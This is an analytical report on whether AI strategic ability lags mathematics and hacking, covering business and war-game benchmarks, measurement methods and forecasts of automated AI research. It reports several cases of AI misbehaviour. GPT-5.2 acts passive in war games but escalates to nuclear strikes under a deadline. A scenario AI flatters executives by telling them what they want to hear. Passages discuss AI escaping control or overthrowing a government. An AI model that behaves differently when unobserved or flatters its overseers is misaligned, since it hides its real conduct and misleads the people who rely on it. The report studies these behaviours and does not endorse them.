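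In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) gave the exercise to 34 language models and compared their results with earlier ones from 249 MBA students. The researchers disguised the names in the exercise so that models could not recognise it from their training. The score combined total profit, total revenue and the new product's revenue at the end.

Models improved until early 2025, when o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the average student. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 came later and are more capable in general, but they did worse than both those older models and the students. These newer models made high profits but put too little into the new product. Allen and McDonald suggest that AI companies may have been optimising their models for other kinds of test, at the expense of forward-looking judgement.

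The result supports the forecast because it shows general ability rising while performance at strategy falls. But it depends on how the score weighs profit against growth. An owner who cared only about profit over those eight rounds might have preferred the newer models. The manager of a real company has to choose that weighting before performance can be scored, and reasonable shareholders may disagree about it.

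The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. Astra later succeeded at vending machines, so the decline may not have continued.

### Shops, forecasts and simulated wars

The most open test so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit, using real money. In the first round, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting and email, but no human could help and the models could not contact strangers to find customers.

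The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and 77 hours later all 15 had lost money. Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89, because it spent very little.

A model that did nothing would have won, because it would have lost no money. The ranking therefore rewards caution more than business skill, at least over a period this short. Most new human businesses would probably also lose money in their first three days, and Andon Labs' first round had no human entrants for comparison. The low sales are more informative than the losses. Fifteen businesses with advertising budgets found very few customers, although the ban on contacting strangers made finding them harder.

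Longer trials have had mixed results. Futurism describes an earlier experiment in which one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. More recently, Andon Labs has had agents called Luna and Mona manage physical shops. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, closed business deals, and lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. This trade is a strategic choice, but the sales figure excludes costs, so it isn't enough to judge whether the choice was good.

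Forecasting is the nearest thing to a fair contest between AI and top human experts, and the best AI systems are close to superforecasters. The events are real, the answers are clear, and the human opponents are chosen for their records. But someone else writes the questions. A good forecast of whether a rival will attack helps a government, which still has to think of the right question and decide what to do with the answer.

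Crisis simulations test that decision. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, language models played the leaders of rival states. GPT-5.2 was usually passive and tried to limit casualties. Its opponents learned that it would not match their escalation, and they gradually wore it down. But when the game had a deadline, GPT-5.2 suddenly launched a major nuclear escalation that its opponents had not expected.

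3DTested's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* adds that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were the other players, and that the models launched larger, strategic strikes three times. The rules of a game can produce this behaviour, so the 95% figure alone does not prove reckless judgement. In Ricci's *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models fought one-on-one in a simple war game, and a rush for nuclear weapons decided most matches. Ricci attributes the pattern of launches largely to the rules, under which both sides choose secretly and simultaneously. To tell whether models are more reckless than people, researchers would have to put experienced officials through the same crisis.

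GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is more worrying than the percentage, because someone who watched only the games without a deadline would have concluded that the model was safe and predictable.

### Who the machines are compared with

The forecast is partly about expert level, so it matters who the human players are. In most of these tests, they are beginners or students, or there are no human players at all.

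| Test | Human comparison |
|---|---|
| Civilization V and VI | None |
| Diplomacy with language models | None |
| Earthborne Rangers | 13 paid players of mixed experience |
| Vending-Bench 2 | An estimate of good play |
| FM-Bench | Six first-time players |
| Back Bay Battery | 249 MBA students |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | None |

The tests of mathematics and hacking compared AI with Olympiad medallists and professional hackers, a much more demanding standard than the strategy tests used. Except in forecasting, nobody has compared frontier models with leading strategists in a similar test. The results so far can support a claim that AI is competent at some management games, but not an estimate of when AI reaches the level of a top executive or statesman.

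Researchers also lack an agreed measure of open-ended strategy. The tests score different things, and their rankings conflict. Claude Fable 5 came first at running a football club, but Distill Intelligence reports that it underperformed at running vending machines. If both tests measured the same general strategic skill, a model this far ahead in one should not struggle in the other. Perhaps strategy is a collection of separate skills, or the scores depend mainly on something other than strategy.

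### The software around the model

One candidate is the software that connects a model to the test. It controls what the model sees and what happens when a conversation grows too long for the model to handle. Small design choices in this software can matter more than which model is tested.

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the same model:

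| Reasoning effort | Notes only | OpenAI's memory software |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the better software and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The human results came from about 500 members of the public. Astra mostly needed a better memory, though the first column alone could suggest that it was poor at exploring and planning. ARC Prize cautions that these puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

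No single setup is fair to every model. In Earthborne Rangers, software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. When it did this sooner, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. In Civilization V, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model summarise the situation for the model playing the game. The summaries raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99.

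The wording of the instructions can change how often a model wins. In the Diplomacy tests, small models kept ordering their units to stay where they were. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, telling one model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small's wins rose from three out of ten to nine out of ten, with no change to the model itself. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

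Some researchers now vary the software deliberately. *FromPitch2Board* (2026) tests different models with different software in the same football world, and also varies how much of the club each model controls. Unlike a leaderboard with one setup, designs like this can show whether a low score comes from the model, the software or the size of the job.

### Poor strategy or poor memory

How long strategy lags depends heavily on why the scores are low. Engineers can improve a model's memory or remind it to check on its rivals without finding a way to grade strategies, but poor judgement would be harder to fix.

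Much of the evidence points to problems with memory and attention, and Astra's puzzle scores are the best example. Ricci found that about 58% of illegal moves in the war game came from mistakes about the state of play, such as acting on things the model could not see. In Civilization VI, the models often lost without checking information that would have warned them. An outside audit of the Earthborne Rangers test found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

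But memory can't explain everything. Back Bay Battery has only eight rounds, and the software gave the models all the information they needed, yet several of the newest ones still neglected the new product. At every decision, Opus 4.8 could see its own advice to spend the cash. When Epoch AI gave models an expert's guide to Earthborne Rangers, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21. A later guide with exact step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models had trouble turning general advice into specific moves.

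The Diplomacy result is harder to classify. A small model attacked well enough to win nine games out of ten, but only after a better prompt told it to attack. One could call that a bad habit rather than a lack of ability, but open-ended strategy includes noticing when an approach is too passive. The researchers noticed the model's passivity by watching many games and comparing the results, which a president or chief executive facing a decision for the first time cannot do.

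## Comparing the three abilities on one scale

Comparing a vending-machine balance of $15,515, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a successful hack requires a common unit. One option is to measure each result by its distance from human performance.

### Distance from the human average

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure of this kind. They work at Google DeepMind. For each task, they calculate

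z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how much they vary. The fraction is the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations. The rest of the formula keeps that distance between −C and C. If C is 3, a value of 5 becomes 3 and −5 becomes −3.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z′ values across N tasks:

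J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(z′ − average z′)² ]

A J of zero means the model is equally far above or below people at everything, so a uniformly terrible model also scores zero.

Morris and colleagues use two tests as an example. On AIME, a 15-question American mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

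| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, so z′ = 1.99 | 41%, so z′ = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, so z′ = 2.29 | 75%, so z′ = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z′ values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more at visual reasoning than at mathematics.

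Some of that fall may come from the contest's maximum score. A perfect 15 is only 2.50 standard deviations above the average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor could gain at most 0.51 in mathematics. Saturated tests therefore make models' abilities look more even than they are. The mathematics average also comes from contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle average comes from people in general. If both averages came from the general public, Gemini would be further ahead in mathematics and J would be higher.

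Clipping is a more serious problem for the forecast because it can make J fall while the gap between the abilities grows. Suppose that C is 3 and a model is 6 standard deviations above people in mathematics and level with them in strategy. The clipped values are 3 and 0, so J is 1.5. Without clipping, it would be 3. If a later model reaches 12 in mathematics and 1 in strategy, the gap grows from 6 to 11, and J without clipping would rise from 3 to 5.5. With clipping, J falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so anyone who followed only J would think that strategy was catching up.

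Morris and colleagues clip the values because otherwise one hugely superhuman score would outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do would give an infinite value. They concede that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary", and suggest setting it at the level of the top 1% or 0.1% of people, which is 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations. This ceiling makes C easier to interpret, but it still hides any progress beyond the best humans, and AI has already proved theorems that no mathematician could. They also suggest a measure that uses medians, which is less affected by extreme values.

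They also suggest that a very jagged AI might pose less risk of escaping human control, because it would need people to cover its weaknesses. A rising and smoother profile might mean that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, but if it is right, a falling J is a warning, and it matters a great deal whether J fell because strategy improved or because mathematics scores hit their ceiling. The full list of z′ values would show which, so it is more useful here than J.

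Nobody can yet fill in that list for strategy, because the formula requires the average and spread of human scores, and most of the strategy tests provide neither.

### Time horizons outside software

Time horizons need less human data because they depend only on how long people take to do each task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses them to compare nine benchmarks, combining mostly published scores with measured or estimated human working times.

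| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving a Tesla | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

The models of early 2025 could thus do software tasks that took a person an hour or two, but on the main test of computer use they could handle only a minute or two of human work. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind software. Much of the trouble seems to have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which the test's designers had blamed for 75% of the failures they examined. METR notes, however, that this might not explain the poor results on a second test, which let models read the code of web pages.

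METR found no type of task where progress had levelled off, but it warned that its data were noisy and came mostly from tasks AI is relatively good at. It had very little evidence on domains where AI progresses slowly, so it could not tell whether they usually catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

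These figures are now out of date, and METR's later work has mostly refined how it measures software skills. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 but did not repeat the comparison. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of 100 or 1,000 or more. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks. One was scoring philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

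### Turning a ratio into a lag

"A hundred times shorter" sounds like a gap of decades, but horizons grow exponentially, so the gap in time is much smaller. Let R be the longer horizon divided by the shorter one, and let D be the doubling time of the slower domain. After t months, the slower domain's horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). It reaches the faster domain's present horizon when that factor equals R, so

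lag = D × log₂(R)

This is the gap, G, at the level the faster domain has reached today. A ratio of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which take about 27 months if each doubling takes four months and about 46 months if each takes seven.

| Ratio | Doublings | Lag if D is 4 months | Lag if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 46 months |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 40 months | 70 months |

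For computer use, with a ratio of 50 and a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a lag of just under 23 months, close to METR's own figure of two years.

Errors in the ratio have a limited effect on the lag because the formula uses the ratio's logarithm. If one horizon were too high by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found, and the other too low by the same factor, the ratio would be off by a factor of about 5.3. At a doubling time of four months, that would change the lag by about ten months. The doubling time has a larger effect. In METR's January update, the software horizon doubled every 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. With a ratio of 100, those figures give lags of about 43, 29 and 19 months, a range of two years.

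The lag stays the same only if the horizons in both domains double at the same pace. Suppose the faster horizon doubles every four months, the slower one doubles every seven, and the ratio between them today is 100. In 28 months the faster horizon will have grown 128-fold and the slower one 16-fold. The ratio will then be 800, and the lag will have grown from 46 months to about 67. Someone looking at only one of the two trend lines would not see the lag growing.

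The formula also assumes that the slower domain keeps doubling at a steady rate, but some doublings may be much harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that measured software horizons have grown exponentially. But a tenfold ratio between two domains' horizons could mean a short lag or a long one, depending on where it falls on the scale.

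Nobody can calculate a lag for strategy, because there is no agreed time horizon to put into the formula. The numbers above illustrate the method and don't estimate when AI will master strategy. Human time may also be the wrong measure. METR found that the length of a video hardly affected whether models could answer questions about it, and cautions against calculating horizons where length and difficulty are so loosely related. Strategy may be similar. A president can decide in five minutes to start a war that lasts ten years, and neither duration is a good measure of how hard it was to decide well.

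### One general factor

Strategy may improve along with mathematics and hacking, or it may have to be improved separately. Researchers investigate this by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Neither a jaggedness index nor a ratio of horizons shows whether the three abilities will improve together.

AI models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

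Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first component, that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variation, one number is enough to predict a model's score on every test. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounts for about half the variation and gives fairly similar positive weights to tests of science, coding and mathematics.

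Later studies mostly found a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten common benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4% across 12 benchmarks. The equivalent share in tests of people is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

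The share of variation that the first component explains depends on which tests the researchers choose. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks like those psychologists give people, and the first component explained only 39% of the variation. Scores on common AI benchmarks may correlate so strongly partly because the benchmarks resemble each other.

The result also depends on which models researchers choose. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at practically everything, so any two benchmarks will appear to agree if the sample covers enough years. Zhu found that release date accounted for half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to just under 60% on the measure used for this comparison, so a large general factor remains among models of the same age. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64%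 once companies began releasing models specialised in reasoning. This would suggest that AI abilities are becoming less correlated, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a trend.

Zhu's study comes closest to the question about strategy, because four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work. If practical work depended on a separate ability, scores on those four should have varied together as a factor distinct from the academic tests, but they did not. When Zhu predicted a model's score on each work benchmark from its other scores, three factors did slightly better than one with the best-fitting method, but one factor did better with a different family of methods. So a single number leaves out only a little information. The work benchmarks consist of professional assignments and multi-step use of tools, which are still very different from politics or war.

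These findings make it unlikely that AI's abilities develop entirely independently. If strategy behaves like the skills these tests measure, it should improve as they do. The exception so far is the Back Bay Battery exercise, where newer and generally more capable models did worse than older ones.

### Why a gap can last anyway

A general factor says nothing about how far one ability is behind another. Before looking for common factors, researchers usually rescale each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, which removes any difference in level. An invented example shows the effect:

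| Model | Mathematics horizon | Strategy horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 1 minute | 60 |
| Second | 2 hours | 2 minutes | 60 |
| Third | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 60 |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 8 minutes | 60 |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation. Yet strategy is always 5.9 doublings behind, or almost two years if the doubling time is four months. The gap can widen without weakening the factor. If strategy doubled half as fast, the fourth model's strategy horizon would be 2.8 minutes and the ratio would be about 170, but the correlation would still be perfect on a logarithmic scale.

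Epoch AI's separate ratings for mathematics, software and hacking do not solve this problem. In its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model rated 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as one would expect from a model rated 160 overall. Epoch AI scales the ratings so that every domain rises at the same overall pace, and warns that they therefore cannot show long-term differences in progress. Like the clipped jaggedness index, they would not show a gap that widened steadily for years.

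How long a gap lasts depends more on what causes the general factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a company that improves it to get better mathematics also gets better strategy. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because companies pay to improve all of them at once. Strategy would then lag as long as companies lacked a good way to train it or a reason to spend money on it.

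Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at working as agents but unexceptional at advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The component was only borderline statistically significant. By May 2026 this well-known weakness in mathematics had almost gone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ratings, and six months later Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The ratings don't show whether this quick improvement came from harder training on mathematics or was a by-product of other training.

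## How long the gap may last

AI may stay weak at strategy for years if it has to learn from real events, which unfold slowly. But the gap may close within months if AI systems take over AI research and fix their own weaknesses. Forecasters disagree mainly about how soon AI will automate that research and how much that would speed up progress.

### Why strategy could lag for years

AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in autumn 2025, summarizes interviews with experts about what still prevented AI from doing most intellectual work. One obstacle it describes is that many strategic decisions take a long time to show results, and it is hard to tell which action caused which result. Even a company willing to wait ten years for an outcome might not know which of the thousands of decisions to reward. Most of the interviewees think that scaling up today's language models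 will be enough to reach AGI, so even relative optimists see this obstacle.

Much of what good strategists know is also tacit. An experienced minister knows whose support a proposal needs and which threats are empty, and may never write any of it down. A model trained on text would have to learn this on the job. Some of the experts thought AGI impossible unless models can keep learning from experience after release. AISI said current models arguably had no natural way to do this.

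The written record doesn't show how rejected options would have turned out. It can also mislead, because opponents learn from old examples too. Once many firms and governments take advice from AI, records of people competing without it will become a poorer guide.

Parts of the experts' list are now out of date. Most of the experts named the failure to produce original scientific insights as a major shortcoming, and about a year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AISI also noted that if the trend at the time continued, models would complete month-long software tasks by 2030. GPT-6 Astra can already complete tasks that take about a working week, and if that length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in about seven months. But in both cases a computer could check most of the work. Models have not made comparable progress on tasks where feedback is slow and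 ambiguous.

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind and earlier used Moravec's paradox to guess which jobs would resist automation, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If AI reached top-expert level in mathematics and hacking in 2026 but in strategy only in 2040, the gap would be 14 years. That is close to the longest gap in Erdil's median scenario, because full automation includes strategy, which AI might master before other work.

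Erdil's main reason is that he doubts there will be a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data, and research speeds up so much that ten years of progress might take six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues provide some support for him in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, AISI's full report on its interviews, which concludes that much of the progress up to September 2025 came from using more computing power. If that remains true, cleverer researchers without more chips might soon run out of quick gains.

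### How automated research could close the gap

The argument for a short gap runs as follows:

1. AI becomes very good at the checkable parts of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. AI also learns to choose which experiments are worth running, so a company no longer needs human researchers.
3. Research speeds up greatly, even without many more chips.
4. Some of the resulting progress makes AI better at strategy.

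If all four steps hold, today's trends in strategy are weak evidence of when AI will master it. But each step could fail separately, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

AI already does a good deal of the checkable work. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic estimates Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, daily use of AI coding help among the top 10% of researchers by usage rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it.

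METR's assessment is better evidence because its staff spent three months inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, although METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, so a year's work takes about seven months. But Patel notes that METR's estimate concerns well-scoped tasks, which leave out much of what resembles strategy.

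### Choosing what to research

A research leader has to commit scarce chips to an idea months before anyone knows whether it will work. The ability to choose these ideas well, often called research taste, is a kind of strategic skill. If AI cannot learn it, the argument that automating research will give AI strategic skill is circular, because AI would need that skill to automate the research.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so new concepts are worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want a model that scores better, whether or not anyone can explain why, so they would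 gain a great deal from a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already found its central mechanism useful. If most advances are like this, persistence and wide knowledge can replace a good deal of taste. But the example comes from hindsight, and researchers in 2015 had many other promising ideas to combine, most of which presumably led nowhere.

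In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Cindy Wu objects that choosing what to measure is most of the work. She argues that somebody has to turn a vague aim into a score that a model can't cheat, and build the data and exercises to go with it. Patel answers that good general scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A more ambitious test would train an AI only on writing from before 1700 and see how soon it works out general relativity.

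Patel's answer works better for general intelligence than for strategy. A company can measure text prediction within hours, but a better score doesn't show whether the model has become a better negotiator. Patel also points out that improvements have often spread beyond their original purpose. Researchers designed the transformer for translation and later used it to generate images. Strategy could benefit in the same way, as forecasting apparently has, but Back Bay Battery shows that a generally better model can be a worse strategist.

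AI may also need only enough research taste to improve AI, which is a much narrower skill than statecraft. Experiments on small models finish within days, involve no opponent trying to mislead the researcher, and can be repeated if they fail. Research taste is therefore harder to practise than mathematics but easier than politics, and AI could plausibly master it while still being bad at politics.

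### Whether faster research reaches strategy

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of research, because they all need chips for their experiments. Even *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, includes this limit. In it, a company has an AI workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. That is the labour of 1.5 million top programmers, yet it makes the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast. They improve about 50 times as fast later in the scenario, after AI has also surpassed people at choosing experiments.

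Even very fast research cannot speed up an election or a competitor's reply. Suppose that strategy would take L months to catch up at today's pace, that W of those months consist of waiting for real events, and that research becomes s times faster. The remaining time is

W + (L − W)/s

In the earlier calculation, a hundredfold ratio and a seven-month doubling time gave a lag of 46 months. If research goes ten times faster and none of that time is waiting, the lag falls to 4.6 months. If 12 of the 46 months are waiting, it falls only to about 15, and no speed-up in research can bring it below 12. Nobody knows how much waiting strategy requires, and the debate about how long the gap will last is largely about that number.

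*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the essay that proposed the term "strategically superhuman", identifies the same possible limit. An AI trained in a very fast research loop would have to learn almost everything about humans from old records, because people respond too slowly to take part in the training. The author, who posts as benwr, thinks this could possibly keep AI from becoming superhuman at strategy, but doesn't find it plausible.

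In his debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo answers that automated researchers would fix AI's inefficient use of data. Today's models need far more examples than people do. Human statesmen become good after a few dozen serious negotiations and some reading of history, so a few dozen must be enough for some kind of learner. An AI that learned as efficiently would make W much smaller. This reply is serious, but it assumes that automated researchers would find a method that human researchers have sought without success.

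*AI 2027* describes a different route, in which models become good enough at judging subjective work to grade each other's. The company then builds exercises in which a thousand copies of a model must cooperate on a research problem and score higher for more impressive results. Experiments with AI graders suggest caution. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models against a rubric, the models' answers became more complete but less accurate, and an "impressive" result is even less clearly defined than a good medical answer.

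Data could be another obstacle. Patel paid for a study of progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It found that better data explained more of the improvement from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. Patel is reassured that most of the gain came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. These methods help with subjects people have written a lot about, but much of what a strategist needs was never written down.

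### What forecasters expect

Several forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company has roughly reached this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than swap its AI researchers for the best human team in the world. After the assessment, all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues thought the milestone was likely to be reached in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

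Simple extensions of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters' full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a slower pace in May 2026 made the date somewhat later. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast. If the true speed-up were near METR's lower figure of 1.3, much of the case for 2027 would disappear.

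Other forecasters responded to similar evidence. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another forecast, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

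| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
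| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

None of these forecasts is about strategy alone. "Virtually all tasks" presumably includes strategy, so the date forecast for that milestone is roughly the latest date for strategy too. Christiano's event is closest to the danger behind the strategy forecast, but an AI might overthrow a government through hacking or new weapons without being an especially good strategist.

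The AI Futures Project has also estimated the time between milestones, which is a closer measure of the gap. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave their median times from full automation of coding to superintelligence, about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. Since coding is closely related to hacking and superintelligence includes strategy, they expected a gap of roughly one to two years at the level of the best humans, with AI research speeding up throughout.

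These forecast dates deserve some suspicion because they change so quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August. Even the most aggressive of its forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The group was badly surprised by its own model and may be surprised again, in either direction.

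The recent record favours those who expect fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a good reason not to dismiss the 2027 dates, but a weaker reason to expect the same speed in strategy, which has no agreed measure of progress.

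### The order of abilities in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is useful for checking the order of abilities because it gives dates. Its authors described it as one possible future, and 2027 as the most likely year for AGI rather than their median estimate. In the story, the exercises that teach a model to write code also make it a good hacker. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, gave a similar reason in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* for expecting hacking to be among the first AI skills to matter in relations between countries.

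| Ability | In the scenario | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Slightly below the best humans in February 2027 | Two models reliably took over a hardened but undefended test network |
| Coding | Better than the best human programmer in March 2027 | Claude led over a quarter of Anthropic's AI research work |
| AI research, including taste | Better than the best humans in August 2027 | Many forecasters expect this in 2027 or 2028 |
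| Forecasting | Superhuman by December 2027 at the latest | The best systems were close to superforecasters |
| Politics | Superhuman by December 2027 at the latest | No test against experienced politicians |

The table's dates for forecasting and politics come from the scenario's last milestone, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Politics evidently comes late, since defence officials are still asking in August 2027 what would happen if an AI could beat intelligence agencies at propaganda. A month or two earlier, the company's executives are already taking strategic advice from their AI. The AI has a good record on short-term decisions, but it is less useful where results are hard to judge because it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

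So far the order has held up fairly well. Hacking has arrived at about the predicted time or a little early, and strategy is behind. Mathematics was the larger surprise, since none of the scenario's four dated milestones concerns it. Forecasting has also come earlier than one would expect if all the parts of strategy advanced together. The scenario attributes the lag in research taste to longer feedback loops and less data, as Karpathy and Wei's arguments would suggest.

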